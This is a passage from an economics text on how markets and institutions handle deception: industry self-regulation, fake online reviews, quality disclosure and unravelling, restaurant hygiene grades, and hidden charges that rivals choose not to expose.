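Yue and Ingram identify five conditions for this success. The banks were already used to cooperating, because they settled payments together every day. In a panic, the interest on certificates rewarded members who contributed and charged those who drew on the others. The association could inspect, punish and expel members. Its 50 to 60 members worked close together in one city, where news travelled fast and a banker who let the others down had many connections to lose. For most of the period, the government didn't provide a remedy for panics or stop the banks from providing their own.

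The arrangement left out trust companies, which had begun by managing the fortunes of the rich but were competing with banks for deposits by the end of the 1890s. In the panic of 1907 the association refused to help them, which made the crisis much worse. Leaving trust companies out did not stop frightened depositors from thinking of them as similar to banks. The crisis strengthened the case for public regulation, and the Federal Reserve took over in 1914.

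### A programme without penalties

The American chemical industry tried to repair its reputation without any of the Clearing House's powers. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a chemical plant distinguished between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

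Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to reduce its waste but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist, and by the time King and Lenox wrote *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

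King and Lenox tested the programme with the government's records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business. Firms were more likely to belong to the programme if they were dirty by this measure, were in dirtier lines of business, were large or had well-known names. All these firms had more to gain from a better reputation, but the dirty ones could also use membership to hide their poor performance.

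Membership did not make firms clean up faster. After 1990, the yearly rate at which firms cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 points among members. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar firms, though this second result is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for fixed differences between firms. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at the members' record would have thought the programme a success.

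A firm that joins such a programme and changes nothing gives the public a false impression, even though polluting is not necessarily deceptive in itself. King and Lenox point out that this is possible because a reputation differs from a physical commons. An industry can improve its reputation by influencing what people believe, whereas publicity cannot restock a fishery. A trade association may find this easier than getting its members to behave better, so a group's efforts to protect its reputation may not protect customers.

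The nuclear power industry did better, according to a study by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox discuss. Its association had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the association could call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its own assessments, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from governments or campaigners and often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care moved in this direction. A defender of the programme said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

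### The marketplace as owner

Unlike a trade association, a marketplace such as eBay can remove a seller without asking the other sellers, or move that seller's listings to the bottom of the page. It also collects a fee on future sales, so it loses money when a disappointed customer leaves for good. This makes it somewhat like Gordon's single owner of a fishing ground.

Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis studied how eBay might use this position in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015). The site's public scores did little to help buyers, because the median seller had 100 percent positive feedback. Many unhappy buyers leave no feedback, so Nosko and Tadelis divided each seller's positive ratings by its total sales, so that a missing rating lowered the seller's score. The average came to roughly 64 percent. Buyers who had dealt with a low-scoring seller were less likely to buy from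 anyone on eBay again. In an experiment, eBay factored this hidden score into search rankings for some buyers but not others. The buyers who saw better sellers higher on the page were more likely to buy again.

This kind of commons can exist even when buyers can trace a bad product to its seller. An eBay buyer who receives a broken camera knows who sold it. But a newcomer who has made only that purchase has nothing else to judge the site by, and shopping elsewhere is easier than learning which other sellers are reliable. A seller who plans to move on soon has no reason to care about the sales that other sellers lose as a result, and only the marketplace can give it one.

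### Fake reviews

Customers use reviews to find out which firms are honest, so a firm that fakes them can deceive people about everything else it sells. Businesses fake reviews of their rivals as well as of themselves. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied restaurants on Yelp, a review site whose software filtered out about 16 percent of their reviews as suspicious. Restaurants were more likely to commit review fraud if they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains were less likely to, and they also benefit less from Yelp.

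Restaurants that faced more competition were more likely to receive unfavourable fake reviews. This is fairly direct evidence that competition can encourage deception, in this case deception aimed at making other restaurants look bad. The main weakness is that a filtered review is only a suspected fake. Luca and Zervas checked their results against a separate list of businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting soliciting fake reviews, and these data supported their main findings.

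He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, identified fake reviews by watching sellers buy them. During 2020 they found about 23 Facebook groups a day in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. The groups averaged about 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to several. A seller would post a picture of a product and some search terms rather than a link, which Amazon might detect. The reviewer would find the product, buy it at full price, wait about ten days and post a five-star review, which Amazon would label as a verified purchase. The seller then refunded the reviewer through PayPal. For about 15 percent of products, the seller also paid the reviewer extra, $6.24 on average.

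He and colleagues work out when this is profitable. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. On a fake sale, the seller loses the production cost, which is $1-\lambda$ of the price, and a further 17.5 percent in sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission of 8 percent. On each genuine sale that follows, it earns $\lambda - 0.08$ of the price. The number of genuine sales needed to pay for one fake review is therefore

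$$Q = \frac{1.175-\lambda}{\lambda-0.08}.$$

The seller of a $25 product that costs $20 to make needs about eight extra sales to cover the cost of one fake review. If the seller switches to a version that costs $15 to make, it needs only about 2.4. Fake reviews are therefore most attractive to sellers of goods that are cheap to make but priced as if they were better. Fake bad reviews of rivals are probably rarer on Amazon than on Yelp, because anyone who wants to post a verified review of a competitor's product has to buy it from the competitor.

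Some theorists have argued that fake reviews could do little harm. In a model by Dellarocas, good sellers buy the most fake reviews because they have the most to gain from a high rating, so customers can still use the ratings to find the better products. A good new product might also need some fake reviews to get its first customers. To test this, He and colleagues followed about 1,500 products whose sellers bought reviews. Only 94 had been on Amazon for less than a month. The products already had slightly better ratings than their competitors, although earlier fake reviews may have raised those ratings.

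After a seller began recruiting fake reviewers, the average rating in new reviews rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. The number of reviews posted each week roughly doubled, and sales improved for more than a month. Amazon happened to delete a large number of reviews during the study. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletion got little benefit from them, and their products sold significantly worse than those of other sellers who bought fake reviews. This makes it likely that the reviews themselves, rather than advertising or price cuts, caused the extra sales.

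Once the sellers stopped buying reviews, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose substantially. The rise was particularly large for young products, where Dellarocas's argument should have been most likely to hold. Ratings are an imperfect measure of harm, and some customers may have been angry only because they had expected so much. But the fake reviews had raised their expectations, so these customers were still deceived. Honest sellers lose too, since a product that rises in Amazon's search results pushes others down, and a seller that buys reviews to win back its place joins a race to the bottom.

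### When a platform gains by tolerating deception

Amazon deleted about half of all the reviews on the products in this study, and its deletions seemed well targeted. But on average they came more than 100 days after the review appeared, by which time the seller had made its extra sales. A platform may benefit from fake reviews if they increase sales or allow higher prices, as He and colleagues note, and Amazon also collects its commission on the reviewer's purchase. Convincing fakes by real customers are hard to detect, so the delay does not show that Amazon was tolerating fraud on purpose, but it raises the question of how much reason a platform has to remove fake reviews.

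A rough calculation helps. Suppose a platform earns a fee $f$ on each sale and expects future fees of $V$ from each customer. If a share $a$ of deceptive sales would not otherwise have taken place on the platform, and a share $d$ of deceived customers leave, then tolerating deception is profitable when

$$af > dV.$$

A platform might earn a $2 fee on each sale and expect $40 in future fees from each customer who stays. If none of the deceptive sales would otherwise have happened, the platform gains as long as fewer than 5 percent of deceived customers leave. If half of those customers would otherwise have bought an honest seller's product on the same site, the limit drops to 2.5 percent. The platform is therefore most likely to be strict when customers can easily shop elsewhere and blame it for what its sellers do. It has much less reason to be strict if they blame only the seller, have no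 good alternative, or never find out, because a single owner then protects its revenue by leaving the deceivers alone.

Facebook hosted the groups, but any loss of trust mainly hurt Amazon. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, and new ones soon replaced them.

A platform can act against fake reviews by marking them as fake and leaving them up. In laboratory experiments by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, doing so could increase people's trust in the platform. A visible warning also harms the seller that bought the reviews, whereas deleting them only removes their benefit.

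The law can change a platform's incentives by penalizing it for tolerating fake reviews. American and British rules differ on this point. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against a seller of weight-loss supplements over fake Amazon reviews. Its rule on reviews, in force since October 2024, bans buying and selling fake reviews and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive. Firms that knowingly break the rule face civil penalties, and the commission sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. But the rule targets those who create, buy and sell the reviews, and does not make a site liable merely for hosting them.

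Britain puts more of the burden on the platform. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and required sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. In June 2025 Amazon gave the authority a formal undertaking to improve its detection of fake reviews and to punish the businesses and reviewers responsible. This duty gives a platform a reason to act against fake reviews even when the customers they deceive would have kept using the site.

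## When honest firms can prove their claims

An honest firm that shares a reputation with dishonest ones can try to police them, or it can prove its own quality so that buyers judge it on its own. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that if proof costs nothing and buyers draw the right conclusion when a firm offers none, buyers learn the quality of every firm in the market, even the worst.

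### From the best firm down

Suppose five producers sell honey worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 dollars a jar. Each can get a free laboratory certificate that nobody can forge. Buyers know that the five qualities exist but not who sells which, and they pay what they expect a jar to be worth. If nobody shows a certificate, every jar sells for the average, 3 dollars. The producer of the best honey can get 5 by showing its certificate, so it does, and the average for the others falls. Now the next best producer has more reason to show its own:

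| Producers without a certificate | Price of an uncertified jar | Price the best of them could get with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.00 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

Economists call this unravelling. The last producer, whose honey is the worst, may as well stay silent, because buyers can infer its quality anyway. The average quality of the silent producers falls, as the average quality of cars for sale did in Akerlof's used-car market, but Akerlof's owners of good cars kept them, while the good honey producers sell at full price. Each of them reveals its quality, whether or not it is inclined to be honest, because buyers would otherwise lump it in with worse producers. A law making certificates compulsory would therefore change nothing.

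### Where the unravelling stops

Certificates usually cost something. If one costs 75 cents a jar, the three best producers still buy it, but the producer of the 2-dollar honey would keep only $1.25 a jar with a certificate, compared with $1.50 without one. The two worst producers therefore don't certify, and both sell at $1.50. That price matches the average value of uncertified honey, but anyone who gets the worst jar overpays by 50 cents.

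Buyers also have to know what a firm could have proved. Suppose that half the producers at each level have never had their honey tested, and buyers cannot tell which half. A jar may then lack a certificate only because it was never tested, so tested producers of 1-dollar and 2-dollar honey can stay silent and pass as untested. An uncertified jar sells for about 2.57 dollars, which is more than their honey is worth. If buyers don't know that there is anything to disclose, as often happens with hidden charges, they may draw no conclusion from silence.

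The argument fails completely if forgery is free. All five producers would claim to sell the best honey, buyers would ignore the claim, and the price would go back to 3 dollars.

Even when firms can easily offer credible proof of their quality, some of the best may choose not to. Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, can decide whether to receive a public letter grade for hygiene. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of the scheme, found that the better A restaurants tended to decline the grade, while weaker A restaurants and better B restaurants used it to stand out. According to the study, the most likely explanation is that the best restaurants decline the grade to show confidence. Customers who assumed that every ungraded restaurant had poor hygiene would therefore misjudge some of the cleanest ones.

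### Do buyers assume the worst?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in a laboratory whether people treat silence as bad news. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to the receiver, who had to guess it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, only senders with a 1 should have kept quiet.

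Senders did show high numbers and withhold low ones, but many with numbers in the middle also withheld theirs, with good reason, because many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. If receivers guess 2.5 when they see no number, for example, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it. But if all the 1s and 2s are hidden, the hidden numbers average only 1.5. Senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trusting receivers withheld more.

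Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion among receivers who did not get repeated feedback. Regular diners may therefore learn to distrust a restaurant that discloses nothing about its quality, but buyers of credence goods such as car repairs don't get the feedback they would need to learn this.

Shoppers seem to make the same mistake. A study of salad dressings by Alan Mathios found that some makers of less fatty dressings, like makers of the fattiest, left the fat content off the label, although they all knew the figure and could have printed it at almost no cost.

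### When the better firm gives up on naive customers

In *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2016) asked whether competition protects buyers who make this mistake. In their model, two firms each have a product that costs nothing to make and is worth 1 to customers with probability $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. Both firms know the quality of both products, and each can prove its own for free. Sophisticated customers treat silence as a sign of a worthless product. Naive customers, who make up a share $\chi$ of the market, value a silent firm's product at the average, $\theta$.

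A monopolist with a worthless product would stay silent and sell it to the naive customers for $\theta$. Two firms with equally worthless products would undercut each other until the price reached zero, so competition protects naive customers in that case.

The trouble comes when only one firm has a good product. It can charge $1-\theta$, which is low enough to win the naive customers even if its rival gives its own product away. Or it can charge the full 1 and sell only to the sophisticated customers, who make up $1-\chi$ of the market. Serving everybody pays at least as well when

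$$1-\theta \ge 1-\chi, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \chi \ge \theta.$$

If 40 percent of products are good and half the customers are naive, the better firm earns 0.6 by serving everybody and 0.5 by serving only sophisticated customers. It therefore serves everybody, and nobody buys the worthless product. If 60 percent of products are good and a fifth of customers are naive, the better firm earns 0.4 by serving everybody and 0.8 by serving only sophisticated customers. Both firms then vary their prices unpredictably. In the model's solution for these numbers, the better firm charges the full price of 1 two-thirds of the time and between 0.8 and 1 otherwise, while its rival charges between 0.4 and 0.6. A naive customer ends up with the worthless product about 82 percent of the time.

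Naive customers are thus most at risk when nearly everyone else is sophisticated. To win them, the better firm would have to lower its price for everyone, and there are too few of them to make that worthwhile, so it leaves them to its rival. This isn't a race to the bottom, because the better firm keeps its standards and proves its quality.

When many customers are naive, they keep prices down for everyone else. In the example where half are naive, the better firm charges 0.6, but it could charge 1 if all customers knew that the rival's product was worthless. An education campaign or a mandatory disclosure law can therefore leave customers worse off, although a disclosure law does help naive customers when there are few of them. Ispano and Schwardmann (2023), in *Cursed Consumers and the Effectiveness of Consumer Protection Policies*, warn that disclosure by third parties can also leave customers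 worse off.

These results hold only when exactly one firm has a good product. If two firms did, they would compete the price down to zero, and every customer would get a good product. If 60 percent of products are good, the chance that exactly one firm has a good product is 48 percent with two firms but less than 8 percent with five. Even if only one of the five had a good product, the other four would undercut each other, so naive customers would miss out on the good product but would not overpay for a bad one. More competition helps in this model, though two firms are not enough.

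However, a market with one good firm may be more likely than these percentages indicate. When Ispano and Schwardmann let the two firms choose their quality, only one invests in it, because if both proved their quality, at least one would earn nothing.

### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their latest health inspection result in the window. Restaurants that scored 90 or more out of 100 got an A, those in the 80s got a B, and those in the 70s got a C. Restaurants below 70 had to show the score itself.

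Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used tax records to test whether customers responded to restaurants' hygiene. Before the grade cards, changes in hygiene had no measurable effect on a restaurant's revenue. Compulsory cards let restaurants compete on cleanliness. They raised revenue by 5.7 percent at A restaurants, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one, and by 0.7 percent at B restaurants, while revenue at C restaurants fell by 1 percent.

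Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule. Until then, restaurants there received a card but did not have to display it, and those with a B or C did not do measurably worse than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers thought display was compulsory everywhere and assumed that a restaurant without a card in its window had not been inspected yet. B and C restaurants could therefore pass as uninspected, just as poor honey can pass as untested.

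Compulsory cards also raised inspection scores by 4.4 points on average, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. But an unusual number of restaurants now scored exactly 90, the lowest score for an A, probably because inspectors overlooked small violations that would have lowered the grade. Since higher scores might not mean cleaner kitchens, Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records. They estimated that compulsory cards cut admissions for food-related illness by 20 percent compared with the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive disorders.

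This became one of the best-known results in disclosure research, and officials and commentators often cited it when other places considered restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the data do not support it. The original data began in 1995, just after the peak of one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. Contaminated eggs had spread the outbreak across southern California, and cases were already falling before restaurants posted the first grade cards. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles County and by about 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the southern counties outside Los Angeles, they found the same apparent benefit, although none of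 those counties had changed its grading policy.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding that admissions fell relative to the rest of California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that such an effect should have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles. Instead, a fall of the same size appeared across southern California within the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of Los Angeles County's restaurants.

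The outbreak is the much better explanation, so the hospital records are no longer good evidence that grades made kitchens cleaner. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue figures, which are more direct evidence about competition and show that customers rewarded restaurants with better grades. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study in San Francisco, similarly found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to others, and that a prominent warning reduced them by a further 9 percent. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get another.

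Restaurant prices in the Los Angeles area seem to have fallen relative to prices in other regions when the grade cards arrived, although Jin and Leslie treat this as only suggestive. Disclosure raises prices in the model with one good firm, but thousands of Los Angeles restaurants could earn an A, so an A gave a restaurant little power to charge more.

### When buyers know that a claim may be false

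A restaurant cannot easily fake an official grade, but many sellers can simply say that their product is better. *How Limiting Deceptive Practices Harms Consumers* (Piccolo, Tedeschi and Ursino, 2015) models a market in which buyers know this. One of two sellers has a better product, but the buyer cannot tell which. A seller that makes a sale with a false claim expects to pay a fine.

Suppose the better product is worth 10 to the buyer and the other 6, and neither costs anything to make. If the expected fine is more than 4, the worse seller does not pass its product off as the better one, and the better seller charges 4, the whole difference in value. With a smaller fine, both sellers claim to have the better product. The buyer picks one at random and gets a product worth 8 on average. Because the products look the same, competition pushes the price down to the expected fine, below which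 the worse seller would make a loss:

| Expected fine | Price | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| More than 4 | 4 | 6 |

The buyer does best with no fine, despite getting the worse product half the time. A fine of 3 is the worst policy in the table, because it raises the price without stopping the deception. But the better seller earns 4 when the fine is high and nothing when there is none.

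There are several reasons to doubt that regulators should stop fining liars. The better seller could afford to charge less than the fine, but buyers in the model take any unexpected discount as a sign of the worse product. Piccolo and colleagues also select the outcome with the lowest price, though the model allows others in which both sellers deceive at higher prices. With no fine, the price could be as high as 8, which would leave the buyer with no gain from the purchase.

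The model also fixes the quality of each product in advance. Without a fine, the seller of the better product earns no more than the seller of the worse one. If the better product cost even slightly more to make, its seller would earn more by switching to the worse product and keeping the same claim.

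## Why rivals often do not expose hidden charges

Naive customers do not become suspicious when a firm says nothing about a hidden charge, so somebody has to tell them about it. An honest rival seems well placed to do this, but *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) showed why its warning may win no customers. Posner had counted on rivals to expose false advertising, and in 1995 the economist Carl Shapiro made a similar argument about equipment with overpriced parts and servicing. He reasoned that a manufacturer could price everything close to cost, tell buyers the total they would pay, and take them from its competitors.

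### The hotel that tells the truth

In their example, a room costs Hilton $100 a night to supply. Guests don't think about extras such as parking, phone calls and room service when they book, but they then spend $20 on them. The example assumes for simplicity that the extras cost Hilton nothing. Competition for guests pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80, at which Hilton just covers its costs. A rival called Transparent charges $100 for a room with free extras, and runs ads warning people about Hilton's extra charges.

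A guest who hears the warning learns what Hilton's extras cost and how to avoid them. She brings a mobile phone and takes a taxi instead of renting a car that she would have to park. If she would pay $10 to avoid this inconvenience, a night at Hilton costs her $90 in all, and she still books there. Transparent gains no customers from its warning, Hilton loses the $20 she would have spent on extras, and only the guest is better off. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

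Hilton could not keep the room so cheap if every guest learned to avoid the extras. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of guests are naive and pay $\bar p$ for extras, while the rest avoid them at an inconvenience of $e$. The hotel earns $\alpha \bar p$ from extras on the average guest, and competition lowers the price of the room by the same amount. A sophisticated guest prefers Hilton to an honest hotel when

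$$100 - \alpha \bar p + e < 100, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \alpha > \frac{e}{\bar p}.$$

If the extras are priced at $20 and avoiding them is an inconvenience worth $10, the hidden charge survives when more than half of all guests are naive. Suppose 60 percent are naive and the room costs $88. Naive guests pay $108 in total, and sophisticated guests bear a cost of $98, including the inconvenience. The honest hotel, at $100, attracts neither group, because sophisticated guests are already better off and naive guests compare its price with $88. If only 40 percent were naive, the room would cost $92, and sophisticated guests would bear a cost of $102 and do better at the honest hotel. Hotels would then reveal the price of the extras and charge only $10 for them, which is low enough that nobody would bother to avoid them.

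Hilton makes no more money by hiding charges than it would in an honest market. The gain goes to sophisticated guests, who get cheap rooms because naive guests pay the hidden charges. There is also some waste, because sophisticated guests put up with inconvenience to avoid services that cost the hotel nothing to provide.

Inkjet printers are a similar case. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3 percent of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. On Hewlett-Packard's website at the time, that cost took more clicks to reach from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer. A buyer who finds out what ink costs can still buy the cheap printer and print less, or print in draft mode, so she doesn't need an honest manufacturer.

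Customers who pay a charge often enough should learn to avoid it. Suppose a bank's customers face a $20 fee ten times after opening an account, and can avoid it each time with $10 worth of trouble. If naive customers learn to do so after paying eight times, the hidden fee survives only if more than 62.5 percent of customers start out naive. If they learn after paying five times, it cannot survive even if everyone starts out naive. Gabaix and Laibson therefore expect any particular fee to have a life cycle, though new customers keep arriving and firms keep inventing new fees.

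A firm may also keep quiet for simpler reasons. Advertising costs money, and a customer who learns the true cost of printing may decide not to buy a printer at all. Customers might even associate the extra charges only with the firm that mentioned them.

### When the visible price cannot fall any further

The hotel example works only if guests can avoid the extras cheaply. If Hilton's $20 were a compulsory fee, a guest who knew about it would pay $80 plus $20 at Hilton or $100 at Transparent, and so would have no reason to switch. Naive guests would underestimate the price of a stay at Hilton, but they would pay no more in total than in an honest market, because competition would have lowered the room price by the amount of the fee. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies what happens when something stops the visible price from falling that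 far.

In an invented example, several firms sell home alarm contracts. A contract is worth $v = 100$ to a customer and costs a firm $c = 90$ to provide. The fine print contains a compulsory charge of up to $a = 50$, which naive customers ignore. Customers suspect a trick if the advertised price is below $f = 70$, so no firm advertises a lower price. A customer who buys nothing gets $u = 0$.

Suppose first that every firm hides its charge. Since customers ignore the charge, each firm sets it at the maximum, 50. Competition lowers the advertised price to 70, where it stops. Each contract then brings in 120, of which 30 is profit. A firm with a share $s$ of the market earns a profit of $s(f + a - c)$ per customer in the whole market.

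Now suppose that one firm tells everybody about the charges, which the model lets it do for free. Customers realise that they would be paying 120 for something worth 100, so they stop buying from the other firms. The firm that told them can sell to the entire market, but for no more than 100. In general, customers who know the full price pay at most $v - u$, so exposing the charges earns at most $v - u - c$, which is 10 here. Deception survives if, for every firm,

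$$s(f + a - c) \ge v - u - c.$$

A firm can normally win customers by undercutting its rivals slightly, but a firm that exposes the hidden charges must cut its total price from 120 to 100. Customers who learn about the charges also learn that the usual total price is more than the 100 an alarm is worth to them. If the usual total price were below 100, a slight cut would be enough, and deception could not last.

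The number of firms therefore matters when the contract is worth more than it costs, and makes no difference when it is worth less:

| Number of equal firms | Each firm's profit from deceiving | Most it could earn by exposing, if a contract is worth 100 | Most it could earn by exposing, if a contract is worth 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 10 | −5 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 10 | −5 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 10 | −5 |

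When a contract is worth 100, deception can last with two firms and can only just last with three. With four, each firm would rather expose the charges than keep its quarter of the deceptive profit. Once customers can see the full price, competition pushes it down to 90. Each customer then gains 10 instead of losing 20, which is a strong argument for letting more firms into the market.

The condition has to hold for every firm, and the smallest firm is the most likely to expose the hidden charges. If two firms split the market 70 to 30, the smaller one earns only 9 by deceiving and would earn more by exposing its rival. A large firm may therefore want its rivals to earn enough that they don't expose the charges.

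If a contract is worth only 85 to customers and costs 90 to provide, no customer who understood the price would pay enough to cover the cost. A firm that exposed the charges would therefore destroy its own business along with its rivals'. Even with a hundred firms in the market, each earns a little by deceiving customers and would earn nothing by telling them the truth. Every customer loses 35 as a result.

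Sophisticated customers can give firms a reason to expose hidden charges, but only if the product is worth its cost. They refuse to pay 120 for a contract worth 100, so deceptive firms sell only to naive customers, while a firm that exposes the charges can sell to both groups. If a share $\kappa$ of customers are sophisticated, deceiving earns each of two equal firms $15(1-\kappa)$, which is less than the 10 from exposing the charges once $\kappa$ is above one third. If the contract is worth only 85, sophisticated customers won't buy it at any price that covers its cost, so their number doesn't affect whether a firm exposes the charges.

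The model also has an equilibrium in which the charges are always exposed, since a firm gains nothing by hiding its charge once another firm has told customers about all of them. Heidhues and colleagues think the deceptive equilibrium is more likely whenever it is possible, because all the firms prefer it and because the honest equilibrium disappears if exposing the charges costs even a small amount.

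Heidhues and colleagues also infer that if a market has many firms and none has disclosed the hidden charges, the product is probably worth less to customers than it costs, or is worse than an available alternative. This inference assumes that one firm can easily inform everybody, which they call unrealistically extreme. They note that deception is more likely if warnings are costly or reach only some customers. In that case, even a good product could keep its hidden charges in a market with many firms.

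Much of the harm comes from the floor of 70 on the advertised price. If customers were not suspicious of low prices, firms would cut that price to 40. With the hidden charge of 50, the total would be 90, firms would make no profit, and customers who valued the contract at 100 would gain 10, as in an honest market. Customers who valued it at 85 would still lose 5, because the advertised price of 40 would lead them to buy a contract that cost 90 in total.

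Lowering the maximum hidden charge from 50 to 45 cuts the total price from 120 to 115 when there is a floor, because competition holds the advertised price at 70. Without the floor, firms would raise the advertised price from 40 to 45, and customers would still pay 90 in total.

### How a better product can protect a worse one

A better product may not drive out a deceptive one. Suppose a new kind of alarm contract is also worth 100 but costs only 80 to provide, and has no hidden charge. Several firms offer it, so competition brings its price down to 80.

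Sophisticated customers compare the new contract's price of 80 with the old contract's true price of 120 and buy the new one. Naive customers compare 80 with the old contract's advertised price of 70 and keep buying the old one. The market splits into two segments, and only the deceptive segment makes a profit.

Without the new contract, the firms in a four-firm market would have revealed the hidden charges. Once it is available, a firm that reveals them has nothing profitable to sell. Informed customers switch to the new contract, which earns no profit at a price of 80, and the old contract cannot compete because it costs 90 to provide. Deception therefore persists with any number of firms. It also persists with any share of sophisticated customers, because they buy the new contract and no longer give firms a reason to reveal the charges. In the four-firm market, the arrival of a better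 product means that each naive customer loses 20 instead of gaining 10.

Heidhues and colleagues apply this to American mutual funds. Actively managed funds, whose managers choose investments, tend to charge higher management fees than index funds, which track a market. Investors in the model notice the fee for joining a fund but overlook the management fee. The joining fee cannot fall below zero, because US law does not let a fund favour new investors at the expense of existing ones. If most active funds are worse value than index funds, as many researchers believe, ordinary competition should have reduced their number. Instead it grew from 426 in 1975 to 7,223 in 2012. The model also explains why firms would pay brokers to recommend active funds, because those funds are where they make their money. However, some economists think active funds are not worse value, in which case their growth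 would need no special explanation.

### Why firms profit from one another's deception

None of these markets is a commons. In the olive oil example, each additional deceiver cost every bottler 2, whereas an alarm company loses nothing when its rival deceives. Its own margin depends on that rival's silence. With two firms, if one exposed the hidden charges, the other would lose its profit of 15. Customers bear the loss, as they did when buyers of olive oil never learned the truth.

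The profit may still disappear, because a margin of 30 attracts new firms, and firms spend money on advertising and sales commissions to win naive customers. This spending resembles the waste in a crowded fishery, but firms would not recover the money by agreeing to be honest, because honest competition would also leave them with no profit.

Competition does drive out firms that refuse to hide charges, as is commonly argued. A hotel owner who refuses has to advertise a $100 room against Hilton's $80 one, and warning guests doesn't help, so the owner must copy Hilton or close. But Hilton would gain by hiding the price of its extras even if every other hotel were honest, because naive guests ignore extras in any case.

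### When exposing a rival pays

Most of the examples so far involve similar firms, but differences between firms can make exposure worthwhile. The simplest such difference is a cost advantage. If one of two equal alarm companies could provide the contract worth 100 for 75 instead of 90, it would earn 22.5 by deceiving and 25 by exposing. Lower costs raise the profit from exposing more than the profit from deceiving because a firm that exposes the charges sells to the whole market, while a deceptive firm sells only to its share.

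A firm that is bad at hiding charges has a further reason to expose them. Suppose there is no floor on the advertised price. One firm has a cost of 80 per contract and can hide a charge of only 10, while its rival has a cost of 90 and can hide 50. The rival can advertise a price of 40 and break even. If the first firm matched that price, it would take in only 50 and lose 30 on every contract. If it exposes the charges, customers compare total prices, and it can sell at just under 90 and earn almost 10 per contract.

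Market power in the better product can have the same effect. Suppose one firm can provide the new, transparent alarm contract at a cost of 75, while its rivals' cost is 80. It sells the contract at 80 and earns 5 on each. If it persuades naive customers to switch, it earns this margin on them too but loses its share of the deceptive profit. With a tenth of the deceptive market, it gains 5 and gives up 3 per naive customer, so it exposes the charges, but with a fifth it would give up 6, so it does not. If competition removed its advantage in the better product, it would have no reason to expose the charges, so in this case more competition can protect deception.

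Heidhues and colleagues give Vanguard as an example. The company specialises in low-cost index funds and has tried for decades to teach investors about fees. But its margins are thin, and in 1999, when it managed $442 billion, its advertising budget was only $8 million, about the same as that of a rival fund company a hundredth of its size.

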